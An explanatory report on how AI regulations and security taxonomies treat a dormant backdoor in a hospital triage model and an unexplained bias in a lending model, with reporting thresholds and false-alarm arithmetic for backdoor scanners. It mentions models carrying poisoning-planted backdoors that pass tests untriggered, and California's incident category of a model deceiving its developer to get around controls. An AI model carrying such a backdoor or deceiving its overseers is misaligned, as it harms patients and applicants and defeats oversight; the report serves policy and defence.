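The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A dormant backdoor has not led to any of these outcomes, so even a confirmed one is not a serious incident. If someone is seriously hurt, the provider of a high-risk system must report the incident once it establishes that the system is reasonably likely to be linked to the harm. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died.

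Reporting requires a link between the harm and the AI system, so nobody has to show that the data was poisoned. Suppose ten patients suffer serious harm in a year because the triage model ranked them too low. All ten cases would be reportable, although the bias would account for only about two. A regulator might learn of the injuries long before anyone suspected poisoning.

An earlier duty arises under Article 20, which requires a provider to investigate immediately and inform the authorities once it becomes aware that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A confirmed backdoor that could send urgent patients to the back of the queue would almost certainly trigger this duty, but an unexplained alarm from a backdoor scanner might not. The threshold is lower for the hospital, which must stop using the system and notify the provider and the authorities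 if it has reason to think the system may present such a risk.

If the triage model is also a medical device, as such software often is, injuries come under the EU's medical device rules instead. Their definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that "might lead" to death or serious harm. Whether a backdoor that has never activated is a malfunction is debatable, but this definition comes closer to covering such a backdoor than the AI Act's does.

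### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

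Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could argue that a backdoored model isn't deceiving anyone when it passes a test, because it hasn't encountered its trigger.

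New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period can start before an incident is confirmed, once the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Most dormant backdoors would still fall outside the definition of an incident, so suspecting one usually wouldn't trigger the deadline.

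Illinois's frontier-model law is aimed at developers of the most powerful models, so it is unlikely to cover a small triage or hiring model. The state's Human Rights Act is more useful against a hiring bias that develops slowly, because since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the cause.

### Should developers report a suspicion?

The case for early reporting is that every customer has the same weights. If 100 hospitals used the triage model and it ranked 28 extra patients a year too low at each one, a month's delay would add about 230 such errors. One hospital's suspicion may be the only warning the others get. The developer also has a reason to keep calling a finding unconfirmed, since none of these laws specifies what evidence confirms a backdoor.

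The case against is that most early reports could be wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of them but also flags 1% of the clean ones:

Correct alarms: 0.88 × 100 = 88

False alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Share of alarms that are correct: 88 ÷ 1,087 ≈ 8%

If every alarm led to a public warning, about eleven in twelve warnings would concern a clean model. Some hospitals would switch off a useful system, which could delay treatment, and people would soon ignore the warnings.

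A second check makes an alarm considerably more reliable. If another method had the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes were unrelated, about 89% of the models that both flagged would really have a backdoor. But requiring both to flag a model would miss 23 of the 100 backdoors, compared with 12 for the first scanner alone. This favours reporting in two steps, with a confidential notice to the regulator after the first credible alarm and a warning to customers after an independent check or a reproduced payload. The confidential notice would let a regulator see that several companies had doubts about the same model, with little harm to a developer whose model turned out to be clean.

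### Two cases under every scheme

In the first case, an examiner finds a planted backdoor in the triage model before it has hurt anyone. In the second, a lender's model wrongly refuses 22% of eligible applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of others, and nobody knows why. Each law in the table is assumed to be in force and to apply to the model.

| Scheme | Dormant backdoor | Slow bias |
|---|---|---|
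| NIST | Backdoor poisoning | Data or targeted poisoning if planted; outside the taxonomy if accidental |
| MITRE ATLAS | Training data poisoning | The same if planted; otherwise no entry |
| OWASP | Data and model poisoning | The same, even without an attacker |
| NSA and partners | Maliciously modified data | Statistical bias, though easy to mistake for drift |
| CVE | Possible, but versions and fix are hard to state | Very unlikely |
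| AI Act, data duties | Article 15(5) | Article 10; also Article 15(5) if planted |
| AI Act, serious incident | Not before it causes harm | Yes, if it breaches discrimination law |
| AI Act, notice of a risk | Yes, once confirmed | Yes, once the provider knows that it threatens applicants' rights |
| California and New York | Only if it counts as deception with catastrophic risk | No |
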